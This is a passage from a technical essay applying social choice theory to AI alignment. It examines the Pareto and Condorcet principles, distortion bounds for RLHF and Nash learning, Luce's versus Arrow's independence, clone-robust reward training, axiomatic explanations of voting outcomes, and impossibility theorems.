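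The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he objected that the principle applies even when people have conflicting reasons for the preference they share. For example, a worker may support a bill because he believes it will raise wages, while an employer supports it because she believes it will lower them. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement gives a government little reason to pass the bill. They would probably disagree if they knew the facts.

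One reply is to apply the Pareto principle only to choices whose outcomes depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do. From this weaker condition, they derive a collective utility that is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and a collective probability that is a weighted average of individual probabilities. If the duellists get equal weight, each man's chance of winning is 50% and his expected utility is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the collective rejects the duel.

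In 2014 Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a different restriction, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to hold it. The duel fails this test because each man would need a chance of winning above five sixths, and no single set of beliefs can give both men that chance. Swapping an apple for an orange passes, since the two traders differ only in taste.

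These repairs keep what is attractive about the Pareto principle, but they require information that ballots lack. A profile of rankings contains no probabilities, so an auditor working from rankings would count the cancelled duel as a violation. Harsanyi's theorem has the same weakness because it requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that if an AI system's owners disagree about the future, a policy that is Pareto-optimal according to their own beliefs gives more and more weight to the owner whose predictions turn out better. Each owner accepts this at the start because each expects to be the one who gains.

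Shared beliefs can also be false. Suppose ten annotators all prefer an answer that recommends a herbal remedy because they all think it cures the disease. Their beliefs don't conflict, so both restricted principles still endorse the answer, even though it will make the patients worse off by their own standards. A defender of the principles can instead count the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but then an auditor has to know the medical facts as well as the ballots.

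These problems hardly arise in matters of taste. If everyone who reads two poems prefers the first, their agreement hides no disagreement about the facts, and a system that favours the second is very hard to justify. The Pareto principle is less secure for advice, forecasts and policy, where people choose between responses partly by the consequences they expect. Amartya Sen found that the principle can also conflict with individual rights, even where beliefs play no part.

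### Preferences against values

A more general objection is that alignment concerns values, and preferences represent values poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the opposing view preferentist, and describe a preference as an extremely thin concept, an ordering of two options without the reasons for it. Suppose an annotator prefers a warm, truthful answer to a cold, false one. The ballot is the same whether the reason is honesty or warmth, but the chatbot should next choose a cold, truthful answer over a warm, false one if the reason is honesty, and do the opposite if it is warmth.

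People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small sum of money to either would make the person prefer it, but often it doesn't. A ballot that doesn't allow ties still makes the person rank one above the other, and the Pareto principle treats that ranking the same as a firm conviction.

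The result also depends on which preference users are asked about. In another example from the paper, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. If asked what such a model should do, all things considered, they might also consider the law and authors' interests. Everyone could even prefer the permissive model for their own enjoyment and the restrictive one on principle. The model that the Pareto principle favours would then depend on which question the survey used.

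*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the complaint beyond RLHF to kidney exchanges, school-choice systems and recommender systems. It proposes "thick" models that represent the structure of people's values, and criticizes plain-text constitutions for not specifying what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also extends the complaint, arguing that current training methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone, even within frameworks designed for pluralism.

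Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing preferences as the target of alignment with standards that fit a system's social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, for instance, helps its user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and may refuse to help a user harm someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, and need not first discover which moral principles are true.

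Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because these give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't adequately address the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They argue that systems should instead be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies the parties as the user, the developer and society, and suggests public deliberation as a way to settle what each may claim.

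This account shows a gap in the Pareto principle, which considers only the preferences of those who vote. Suppose all the annotators prefer a chatbot that will find any private person's home address on request. The principle then requires the system to follow their preference, even though the people whose addresses it reveals never voted. If those people join the vote, the preference is no longer unanimous and the principle no longer applies.

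Defenders of preference aggregation can respond by changing the question on the ballot, asking annotators which response the system ought to give instead of which one they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that RLHF annotators usually judge by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so many ballots already record value judgments. Defenders can also let everyone affected vote. Finally, they can argue that a fair process needs some rule for combining views if participants still disagree after deliberating, and that it would be hard to call a rule fair if it rejected a principle everyone preferred.

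Another reply to the critics is that someone has to decide when to override people in the name of their values, and developers with this power could easily abuse it. The critics' alternative is open to such abuse because a standard such as "good assistant" leaves a great deal to interpretation. The objections are strongest against casual preferences collected from a few annotators, and much weaker against the considered judgments of everyone affected about what a system should do. If those judgments are unanimous, a false shared belief is one of the few good reasons to depart from them.

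### Strength of preference

The Condorcet principle applies much more often than the Pareto principle and is a stronger requirement. Suppose a proposed change to a chatbot would benefit 51 people by 0.1 each and harm 49 people by 1 each. The change wins a majority vote by 51 to 49, which makes it the Condorcet winner because there are only two options. The 51 people gain 5.1 in total and the other 49 people lose 49, a net loss of 43.9.

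If the 51 gained 1 each and the 49 lost 0.1 each, the change would instead bring a net gain of 46.1. The ballots are identical in the two cases because they don't record the size of each gain or loss, so no rule that uses only rankings can get both right. Switching from Copeland to Borda would therefore make no difference in this example.

The sums assume that one can compare the strength of different people's preferences, which many economists have doubted since the 1930s. Asking people how strongly they feel also gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that a system can remove this incentive by recording only which side each person takes on each question. Counting votes equally also avoids the substantive judgment that the 49 losses are ten times the size of the 51 gains.

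Computer scientists measure the possible loss by a rule's distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any choice could achieve by the average utility of the rule's choice. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. Suppose that without the change, the 49 each have a utility of 1 and the 51 have 0, and that with it, the 49 have 0 and the 51 each have 0.1. The average utility is 0.49 without the change and 0.051 with it, so the ratio for majority rule is about 9.6. If the 51 gained only 0.001 each, the ratio would be about 960.

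To stop anyone from counting for more than others, theorists often require each person's utilities to add up to 1. The Condorcet principle can still lead to a very bad result, as three voters and four alternatives show:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Second | x | x | x |
| Third | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Alternative x, every voter's second choice, beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins under Borda with 6 points to each rival's 4. If a second choice is worth almost as much as a first, x is clearly the best of the four. But if voters care only about getting their favourite, x is worth nothing to any of them, and the distortion ratio is infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) report in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Borda and all rules satisfying the Condorcet principle have infinite distortion in this setting, while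 Plurality has the lowest distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance. They take this partly as a mark against the measure, since few social choice theorists recommend Plurality.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

The Condorcet principle does not restrict which alternative a rule elects when majority preferences form a cycle that leaves no Condorcet winner. If a large number of people rank three alternatives at random, this happens in about 9% of profiles, and with five alternatives it happens in about 25%. In these profiles, a majority prefers some other alternative to whichever one the rule elects.

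Reward training also has to choose among responses, even when annotators support them equally. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that if three responses form a perfectly balanced cycle, chance variations in training will probably give one of them a slightly higher reward, and the model will then favour it. The paper recommends a maximal lottery, which chooses at random with carefully set probabilities.

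Let M(y, y′) be the share of voters who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p is maximal if, against every other lottery q,

Σ p(y) q(y′) M(y, y′) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all pairs of alternatives. In other words, if someone draws one alternative from p and another from q, then on average at least as many voters prefer the draw from p as prefer the draw from q.

Suppose 35 voters rank x, y, z in that order, 40 rank y, z, x, and 25 rank z, x, y. Then x beats y by 60 to 40, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 65 to 35, so the margins are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Borda would elect y, while the maximal lottery chooses x with probability 50%, y with 30% and z with 20%. Against a rival that always offers x, the lottery loses by 0.2 when it draws y and wins by 0.3 when it draws z, so its average margin is −0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0. Its average margins against y and z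 are also zero.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the method satisfies the Condorcet principle. It also gives an answer when there is no such winner, but people may then get different answers to the same question. That may be reasonable when the public is divided over which joke is funniest, but it is worrying when a patient asks which of three drugs to take.

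Language models already produce responses at random, so developers can build the lottery into training. In Nash learning from human feedback, they train a model to predict how often people will prefer one response to another. They then train the language model against opponents, typically copies of itself, to produce the response people will prefer, until no opponent can beat it on average. Halpern and colleagues note that, for a single prompt with a finite set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

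### How much welfare the methods can lose

With two options, a maximal lottery always follows the majority. Gölz and colleagues defend it against the 51-to-49 problem by assuming that people sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so more often when the two are close in value. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the shared rewards replaced by β times that person's own utilities. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 10, a person to whom y is worth 0.1 more than y′ chooses y 73% of the time, and a person to whom it is worth 1 more almost always does. Vote totals therefore partly reflect how strongly people prefer one response to the other. In the example, the 51 choose the change 73% of the time and the 49 almost never do, so the change wins 37% of comparisons and the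 maximal lottery rejects it. The change wins only if β exceeds about 39.

The information is imperfect, and Gölz and colleagues calculate how imperfect. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many alternatives. To see why, let β be 5 and suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from alternative a and nothing from the rest. The other 80% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the rest. Then a wins 50.1% of its comparisons, and all other pairs split evenly. With slightly different numbers every pair would split evenly, and the data would give no clue that a is special. Yet a has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. A method that can only guess will usually miss a, and so lose a factor of about 2.5.

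Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. At the end of ideal training, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, U*. Gölz and colleagues show that a model with average utility U satisfies

win rate − 1/2 ≤ β(U/4 − ℓU*)

where ℓ = [1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2]/β. The left side can't be negative, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β). The proof uses only the fact that the model is never beaten on average. It therefore also covers a Condorcet winner, if one counts the majorities in these error-prone comparisons.

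For Bradley–Terry training without the drift penalty, the guarantee is weaker:

| β | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Proved ceiling for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The upper bound on distortion for Bradley–Terry training is D(β) squared. The true distortion may be lower, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always above the Nash figure when there are three or more alternatives, and that for large β it is at least about twice as high.

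With the drift penalty, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. The distortion of RLHF, however, can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of sampling the comparisons it has no upper limit. The proof uses a response c that is very common in the comparison data but that the starting model hardly ever produces. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 1,000 gets a utility of 1 from b and nothing from a or c, while everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it. If c appears in the data more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, the fitted reward for b is higher than for a. The penalty keeps the model from switching to c, so training moves it towards b, which has a hundredth of a's average utility.

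This worst case requires a strange mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses in the same proportions as the starting model produces them.

Ratings from real people suggest that typical losses are smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group that fared worst. Its guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that meets the same theoretical bound for each of a chosen set of overlapping groups. Their method reduced the worst-group average to 1.08.

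Their method can give different answers to different groups. If half the users value only one response and the other half value only another, no single policy can achieve an average utility above one half, but a system that knows which group each user belongs to can satisfy everyone. This personalisation avoids the conflict that the Pareto and Condorcet principles are meant to settle. It isn't available when the answer affects people other than the user.

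The bounds thus give majority-based training a welfare defence that the Condorcet principle alone does not provide. But this defence depends on people making mistakes. As they choose more reliably, β rises and the guarantee weakens without limit, so a barely interested majority can again outvote a minority that cares intensely. The defence also assumes that errors reflect weak preferences. Someone with a lot at stake may choose almost at random because the responses are technical or the task is badly paid, and the model then treats that person as nearly indifferent.

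Better data would help more than a better voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per annotator can, under some assumptions about people's utilities, reveal the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. How long annotators take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

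### Whose preferences should count

A system that achieves higher average utility still may not be aligned with everyone it affects. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every person with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that RLHF on pooled labels works like a lottery over annotators. They use Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming for a weighted sum of utilities, then examine how different methods affect each person. A lottery over annotators gives people no reason to lie, and it follows their preferences when those are identical. But it can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a small group cares intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

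They found little sign of this pattern in four sets of real choices. In the data on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength. In the data on trolley problems and chatbot responses, people disagreed about direction too, but the lottery still lost only a limited share of possible welfare in all four sets.

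Their proposal to set a floor under each person's welfare shows what the two principles leave undecided. Suppose a system must settle two yes-or-no questions. On the first, 51 people gain 0.1 each from a yes and 49 lose 1 each. On the second, the same 51 gain 1 each from a yes and the same 49 lose 0.1 each. Majority voting produces two yeses, which leaves each of the 51 better off by 0.55, and each of the 49 worse off by 0.55, than if a coin were tossed for each question. A floor at the coin-toss level rules out that result. The system can instead answer no to the first question and yes to the second, which leaves all 100 people 0.45 better off than the coin tosses would.

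Both pairs of answers satisfy the Pareto principle, because the 51 prefer two yeses and the 49 prefer the compromise. The Condorcet principle selects two yeses. To choose the compromise, someone has to decide that the system should protect the 49.

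## Does independence capture interpretability?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou last pair independence with interpretability. This pairing concerns whether people can understand a rule's choice by looking at two alternatives at a time, whereas the Pareto and Condorcet principles concern which alternative the rule elects.

Machine-learning researchers use "interpretable" in more than one sense. Some mean that researchers can trace how a network's weights turn an input into an output. Others mean that the people who receive a decision also get an explanation they can check, dispute or use to predict the next decision. A bank could print every multiplication its model performed without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision. It could also truthfully tell the applicant that an income $2,000 higher would have led to approval, even if nobody could follow the model's computation.

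### Breaking a decision into pairs

If a rule satisfies independence on every profile, its decisions break into pairwise parts. Say that a group of voters knocks out y in favour of x if, on some profile, exactly that group prefers x to y, x wins and y loses. Independence then guarantees that y loses on every other profile where exactly the same group prefers x to y. On any profile with a loser, the group that prefers a given winner to a given loser knocks out that loser. The winners on a profile are therefore the alternatives that no group knocks out there, and a list of these groups for each ordered pair of alternatives specifies the whole rule.

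With five voters and three alternatives, there are 32 possible groups and six ordered pairs. The rule therefore needs 192 yes-or-no entries, instead of a set of winners for each of 7,776 profiles. With 55 voters and five alternatives, it needs about 7 × 10^17 entries, compared with more than 10^114 profiles.

Independence helps people explain or audit a result. Supporters of a losing alternative can learn which group of voters defeated it, and that ranking the other alternatives differently would not have changed this. But with 55 voters, the list for a single pair still has 2^55 entries, and independence doesn't require them to follow any pattern.

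### Opaque rules that satisfy independence

With two alternatives, a profile contains only the voters' rankings of those two, so every rule satisfies independence. For example, a network could run 55 ballots through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, and elect a if the result is even and b if it is odd. The network's satisfaction degree would be 100%, but changing one ballot would change the winner about half the time, for no reason anyone could state.

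The same construction works with five alternatives if the network scrambles only the information about who prefers a to b, and never elects c, d or e. This network violates the Pareto principle, since it elects a or b even when everyone prefers c. By Arrow's theorem, dictatorship is almost the only way to satisfy both independence and the Pareto principle with three or more alternatives.

A dictatorship such as "elect voter 1's favourite" is easy to explain, but a network may compute it through thousands of entangled weights. Independence, like the other axioms, does not restrict how a network computes its result, so a perfect score does not help a researcher follow the computation.

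### Clear rules that violate it

Borda violates independence, yet anyone who can add can check a Borda count. Its scores even break into pairwise parts. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Explainable Voting*, use the fact that with n voters and m alternatives, the Borda score of x is

n(m − 1)/2 + ½ × (sum of x's margins against the other alternatives)

where x's margin against y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Take the familiar five-voter profile, in which three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Alternative a has a margin of 1 against b and 1 against c, so its score is 5 + 1 = 6. Alternative b has margins of −1 and 5, so its score is 5 + 2 = 7.

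The explanation of b's victory over a has to mention c, and a defender of independence can fairly object to this. Voters who prefer a may find it strange that b won because everyone ranks b above c, which was never going to win. The explanation is longer than a pairwise one, but it is complete and a voter can verify it. Borda also satisfies a weaker independence condition proposed by the economist Eric Maskin, which allows society's ranking of two alternatives to depend on how many others each voter ranks between them.

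Some rules violate independence even though they use only pairwise tests. One example is the rule that elects every alternative that isn't Pareto-dominated. Suppose voter 1 ranks a, b, c and voter 2 ranks b, c, a. Both prefer b to c, so c loses, while a and b win. If voter 1 now moves c above b, nothing dominates c, and it wins too. Neither voter has changed how they rank a against c, so the rule violates independence for the winner a and the loser c. Yet the original result has a very simple explanation, which is that c lost because both voters preferred b.

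A rule that satisfies independence more often isn't reliably clearer either. According to earlier research that Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite, Borda satisfies independence more often than Copeland, and Copeland more often than Plurality. But Plurality is surely the easiest of the three to explain to a voter.

Another problem is that a network trained only for independence can improve by responding less to the ballots. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's method randomly reorders each ballot, keeping only the order of one pair of alternatives, and penalises any change in the network's outputs for that pair. A network that gives the same output for all ballots therefore incurs no penalty.

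### Three properties with similar names

When researchers write that RLHF assumes or violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", some mean Arrow's axiom and others mean a condition on individual choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Voting theorists also use independence of clones, a condition that concerns duplicate alternatives.

| Property | What changes | What must stay the same |
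|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | How voters rank the other alternatives | The collective verdict between two alternatives |
| Luce's choice axiom | Which other options are on offer | The ratio between the chances of choosing one option and choosing another |
| Robustness to clones | A near-duplicate joins the options | The rewards of the existing options, within a small margin |

Luce's axiom requires that for any two menus S and T that both contain x and y,

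P(x chosen from S) / P(y chosen from S) = P(x chosen from T) / P(y chosen from T)

The Bradley–Terry model has this property built in. Its standard extension to longer menus makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. The ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y is then e^(r(x) − r(y)), whatever else is on the menu.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that people's choices between texts don't work this way. Suppose a chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and half of them prefer dogs and half cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time, so the model gives both the same reward. If "feline" is added with the same reward, the model predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But the dog lovers would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between the other two words,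 so "dog" would keep its half and "cat" and "feline" would get a quarter each.

The false assumption can reverse the ranking of responses when annotators choose from more than two. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% another, and a menu contains two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses get 30% of the choices each, and the less popular one gets 40%. The fitted model therefore gives the less popular response a reward about 0.29 higher than either of the others. If annotators had compared one response of each kind, the popular one would have had a reward about 0.41 higher.

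Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment with a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each query paired one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When each query contained three informative answers and one concise one, its accuracy fell below 50%. The 70% support for informative answers was split among three, leaving each with about 23%, while the single concise answer had 30%.

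More generally, if people are indifferent between responses of the same kind, standard training favours the less popular kind whenever the popular kind's share of places on mixed menus, those containing both kinds, exceeds its share of supporters. For example, if 80% of sampled responses are of the popular kind and each menu has four places, that kind fills about 66% of the places on mixed menus. Training then favours the other kind unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. With menus of two, the threshold is 50%, as it should be.

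Most developers collect pairwise comparisons, which avoids this problem in standard RLHF but not in every training method. Inclusive learning uses the language model's own probability of producing a response as the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible phrasings and 40% prefer one with 100. Training on pairwise comparisons would produce a model that expresses the more popular idea only about 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

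Although Bradley–Terry training assumes Luce's axiom, the ranking it produces violates Arrow's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same five-voter profile to show how an extra option can reverse a result. If the annotators compare only a and b, the fitted reward of a is about 0.41 higher than that of b. If they also compare both with c, the reward of b is 0.31 higher than that of a, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

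This example adds an option, whereas Arrow's axiom keeps the options fixed. But the violation also occurs when all three options are present from the start. When the voters move only c, as in the earlier example of Borda's violation, a's reward rises to 1.24 above b's. Bradley–Terry training with complete comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, so it violates independence in the same cases as Borda.

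RLHF can both assume and violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the term names two different axioms. RLHF assumes Luce's, which concerns the choices a model predicts from given rewards, and violates Arrow's, which concerns how the rewards respond to votes. We can't infer from either whether anyone can interpret the reward model. Every Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Luce's axiom by construction, even when its rewards come from a neural network with billions of weights.

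### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and this can affect the learned rewards even if annotators only compare pairs. Suppose seven annotators rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and three others rank them b, c, a. The Borda scores are 14 for a, 13 for b and 3 for c. Suppose we then add an answer d that differs from c by one synonym, and every annotator ranks it just below c. The scores of a and b become 21 and 23, so b overtakes a, although 70% of the annotators prefer a. Few people would accept a paraphrase of the least popular answer as a reason for ranking b above a.

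Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that rules this out. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever a new response x′ lies within ε of some x in M,

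|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r(z) − r′(z)| ≤ δ for every z in M

where r and r′ are the rewards fitted before and after adding x′. The near-duplicates must thus get almost the same reward, and no existing reward may change much. The definition assumes that the data match the population's true preference shares for every pair, so it sets aside changes due to chance.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry training, with a small penalty to keep the rewards finite, lacks this property. They repair it by giving each response x a weight w(x), the share of the response space that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. The weighted method minimises

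−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where p(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second over single responses.

In one example, the response space is a unit square, and the data contain responses at three corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response 0.1 away from the third changes the first two weights to about 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-duplicates together have 0.42, little more than the third response had alone. Since people's preferences about near-duplicates are also nearly the same, the loss and the rewards hardly change. In the example with ten annotators, a stays ahead of b if a, b and c each start with a third of the weight and c then shares its third with d.

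Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators with different tastes. With standard training, romance descriptions had the highest average reward on the original data, but art descriptions had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they note that it isn't evidence of how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

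The guarantee depends on how developers measure similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers still have to choose how to represent the responses, how to measure distance and which space to compute the weights over. "Take two tablets a day" and "take twelve tablets a day" differ by one word. If the representation places them close together, the method treats them as near-duplicates, although one answer may be safe and the other dangerous. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance.

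Exact duplicates do not affect maximal lotteries. But Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close the copies are.

Robustness to clones removes an arbitrary influence on the rewards, but it doesn't make them easier to understand. Fully explaining a weighted reward would require describing regions of a high-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. A training method can therefore become both more robust and harder to explain.

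### Axioms as steps in an explanation

Axioms can serve interpretability more directly if people use them to argue for a particular outcome. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia gave a short 2019 essay the title *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, had already designed an algorithm that constructs such arguments for Borda. They illustrate the idea with two voters who rank a, b, c and a third who ranks c, b, a. Borda elects a, with 4 points against 3 for b and 2 for c, and a system could justify the result in three steps:

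1. If the first voter were the only one, a should win, because it has unanimous support.
2. If only the other two voted, all three alternatives should tie, because one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.
3. If two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, those should be the winners when the groups vote together. The only common winner here is a.

The principle in the third step is called reinforcement. It makes a decision compositional by dividing the voters into groups, whereas independence divides the alternatives into pairs. Borda satisfies reinforcement, so people can still explain its results through their parts even though it fails independence, the proposed axiom for interpretability.

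Critics can also use a justification to find the step they disagree with. The veto rule elects the alternative with the fewest last places, which here is b. A supporter of that rule can accept the first step but reject the second, because b is the only alternative that neither voter ranks last.

Cailloux and Endriss proved that every Borda outcome can be justified from a handful of axioms, but they did not prove that the justification is short enough to read. Peters and colleagues showed that the number of steps need not grow faster than the square of the number of alternatives. Their algorithm starts with simple profiles whose outcomes are easy to accept, such as a perfectly balanced cycle, which should produce a tie. It then uses reinforcement and related axioms to combine them into a profile with the right majority margins.

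They also proved that explanations using axioms of this kind can't be made fundamentally shorter. On almost every profile with many voters, an explanation needs a number of steps proportional to the number of pairs, because Borda depends on m(m − 1)/2 separate margins and each simple profile supplies only one independent piece of information about them.

The number of voters matters much less. Peters and colleagues applied the method to the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had four main candidates and more than 3,000 voters, and the explanation was barely longer than one for eight voters. But a system that distributes donated food among 300 charities has 44,850 pairs of charities to consider, so its explanations would be too long for anyone to read. For Plurality, the number of steps need only grow in proportion to the number of alternatives. By this measure, Plurality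 is easier to explain than Borda, which reverses their order on independence.

The number of steps in an argument is an imperfect measure of its clarity. Cailloux and Endriss point out that a more powerful axiom can shorten an argument but be harder to accept, so designers have to balance length against intuitive appeal. User studies are needed to test whether people understand the resulting argument.

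Later work extended the approach beyond Borda. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, present a method that searches for a justification of a given outcome using axioms the user supplies. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, made the search efficient enough for practical use. Their algorithm looks for a minimal set of axiom applications that together rule out every other outcome. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, in *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, arrange the reasoning as a readable proof, which can begin by supposing that the outcome was different.

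A justification is only as convincing as its axioms. On the five-voter profile, the Condorcet principle justifies *a* in one step, while the axioms for Borda justify *b*, and both arguments are valid. Boixel and Endriss therefore say that a justification has a normative part as well as an explanatory one.

A good argument for an outcome may also have nothing to do with how the system reached it. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) discusses a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. If there is no Condorcet winner, an official might say that the group used Borda. That identifies the right winner but misleads anyone who cares about the procedure, because the group would have ignored the Borda scores if a Condorcet winner had existed. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception.

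It is easy to make the same mistake with neural networks. A network may elect candidate a in the three-voter example and violate reinforcement on the next profile, so it would be wrong to present the three steps as the network's reasoning. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) stays closer to the rule itself by looking for the smallest part of the ballots that guarantees the outcome. In its simulations, these explanations tended to be shorter when the winner won by a larger margin.

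Users can still check a network's choice from the outside with an axiomatic justification. If their axioms support the choice, they have a reason to accept it, even if nobody can follow the computation. If the axioms imply a different winner, the justification for that winner shows them why they should reject the network's choice.

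## Impossibility theorems: which axioms can hold together

People who judge a network by several axioms at once need to know whether any rule can satisfy them all. No rule can satisfy certain combinations of the five axioms. When a network is judged by such a combination, a violation doesn't show that it was badly trained, because every rule violates at least one of those axioms.

### Anonymity against neutrality

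Anonymity and neutrality conflict even with two voters and two alternatives if the rule must name exactly one winner. Suppose voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b, and the rule names a. If the voters exchange ballots, anonymity requires that a still win. But the exchange produces the same profile as swapping the names a and b on both ballots, so neutrality requires that b win. The same argument applies if the rule names b instead.

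In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, for n voters and m alternatives, a rule that always names one winner can satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle if and only if no whole number from 2 to m divides n. With three alternatives, such a rule exists for five voters but not for six. No such rule exists for 55 voters and five alternatives, the size of the largest elections in two of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's three experiments.

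Two voters with the ballots a, b, c and b, a, c show why. Swapping the names a and b only swaps the two ballots, so an anonymous and neutral rule can't choose a or b as the single winner. It must elect c, which both voters rank last. The same problem arises whenever some number r from 2 to m divides n. The voters can then be split into r equal blocks that all rank the same r alternatives first, in the same cyclic order, with each block starting one place later than the previous one. Any single winner must come from the alternatives that everyone ranks below these r, if there are any.

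The conflict limits the scores a rule can reach. If 100 voters choose at random between two alternatives, they tie on 8% of profiles. An anonymous rule that must name one winner violates neutrality on every tied profile, so its satisfaction degree for neutrality can't exceed 92%.

Shah's *CSC304 Lecture 16* gives two ways to avoid the impossibility: let the rule declare a tie, or let it choose at random with equal chances. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's definition of a voting rule allows ties, so Plurality, Borda and Copeland can satisfy both axioms. A chatbot has to give one response, but it can give each of two equally supported responses half the time.

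### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn every possible profile of voters' rankings into a collective ranking. With three or more alternatives, such a rule satisfies the Pareto principle and independence only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's every preference becomes the collective preference. This holds even when ties are allowed.

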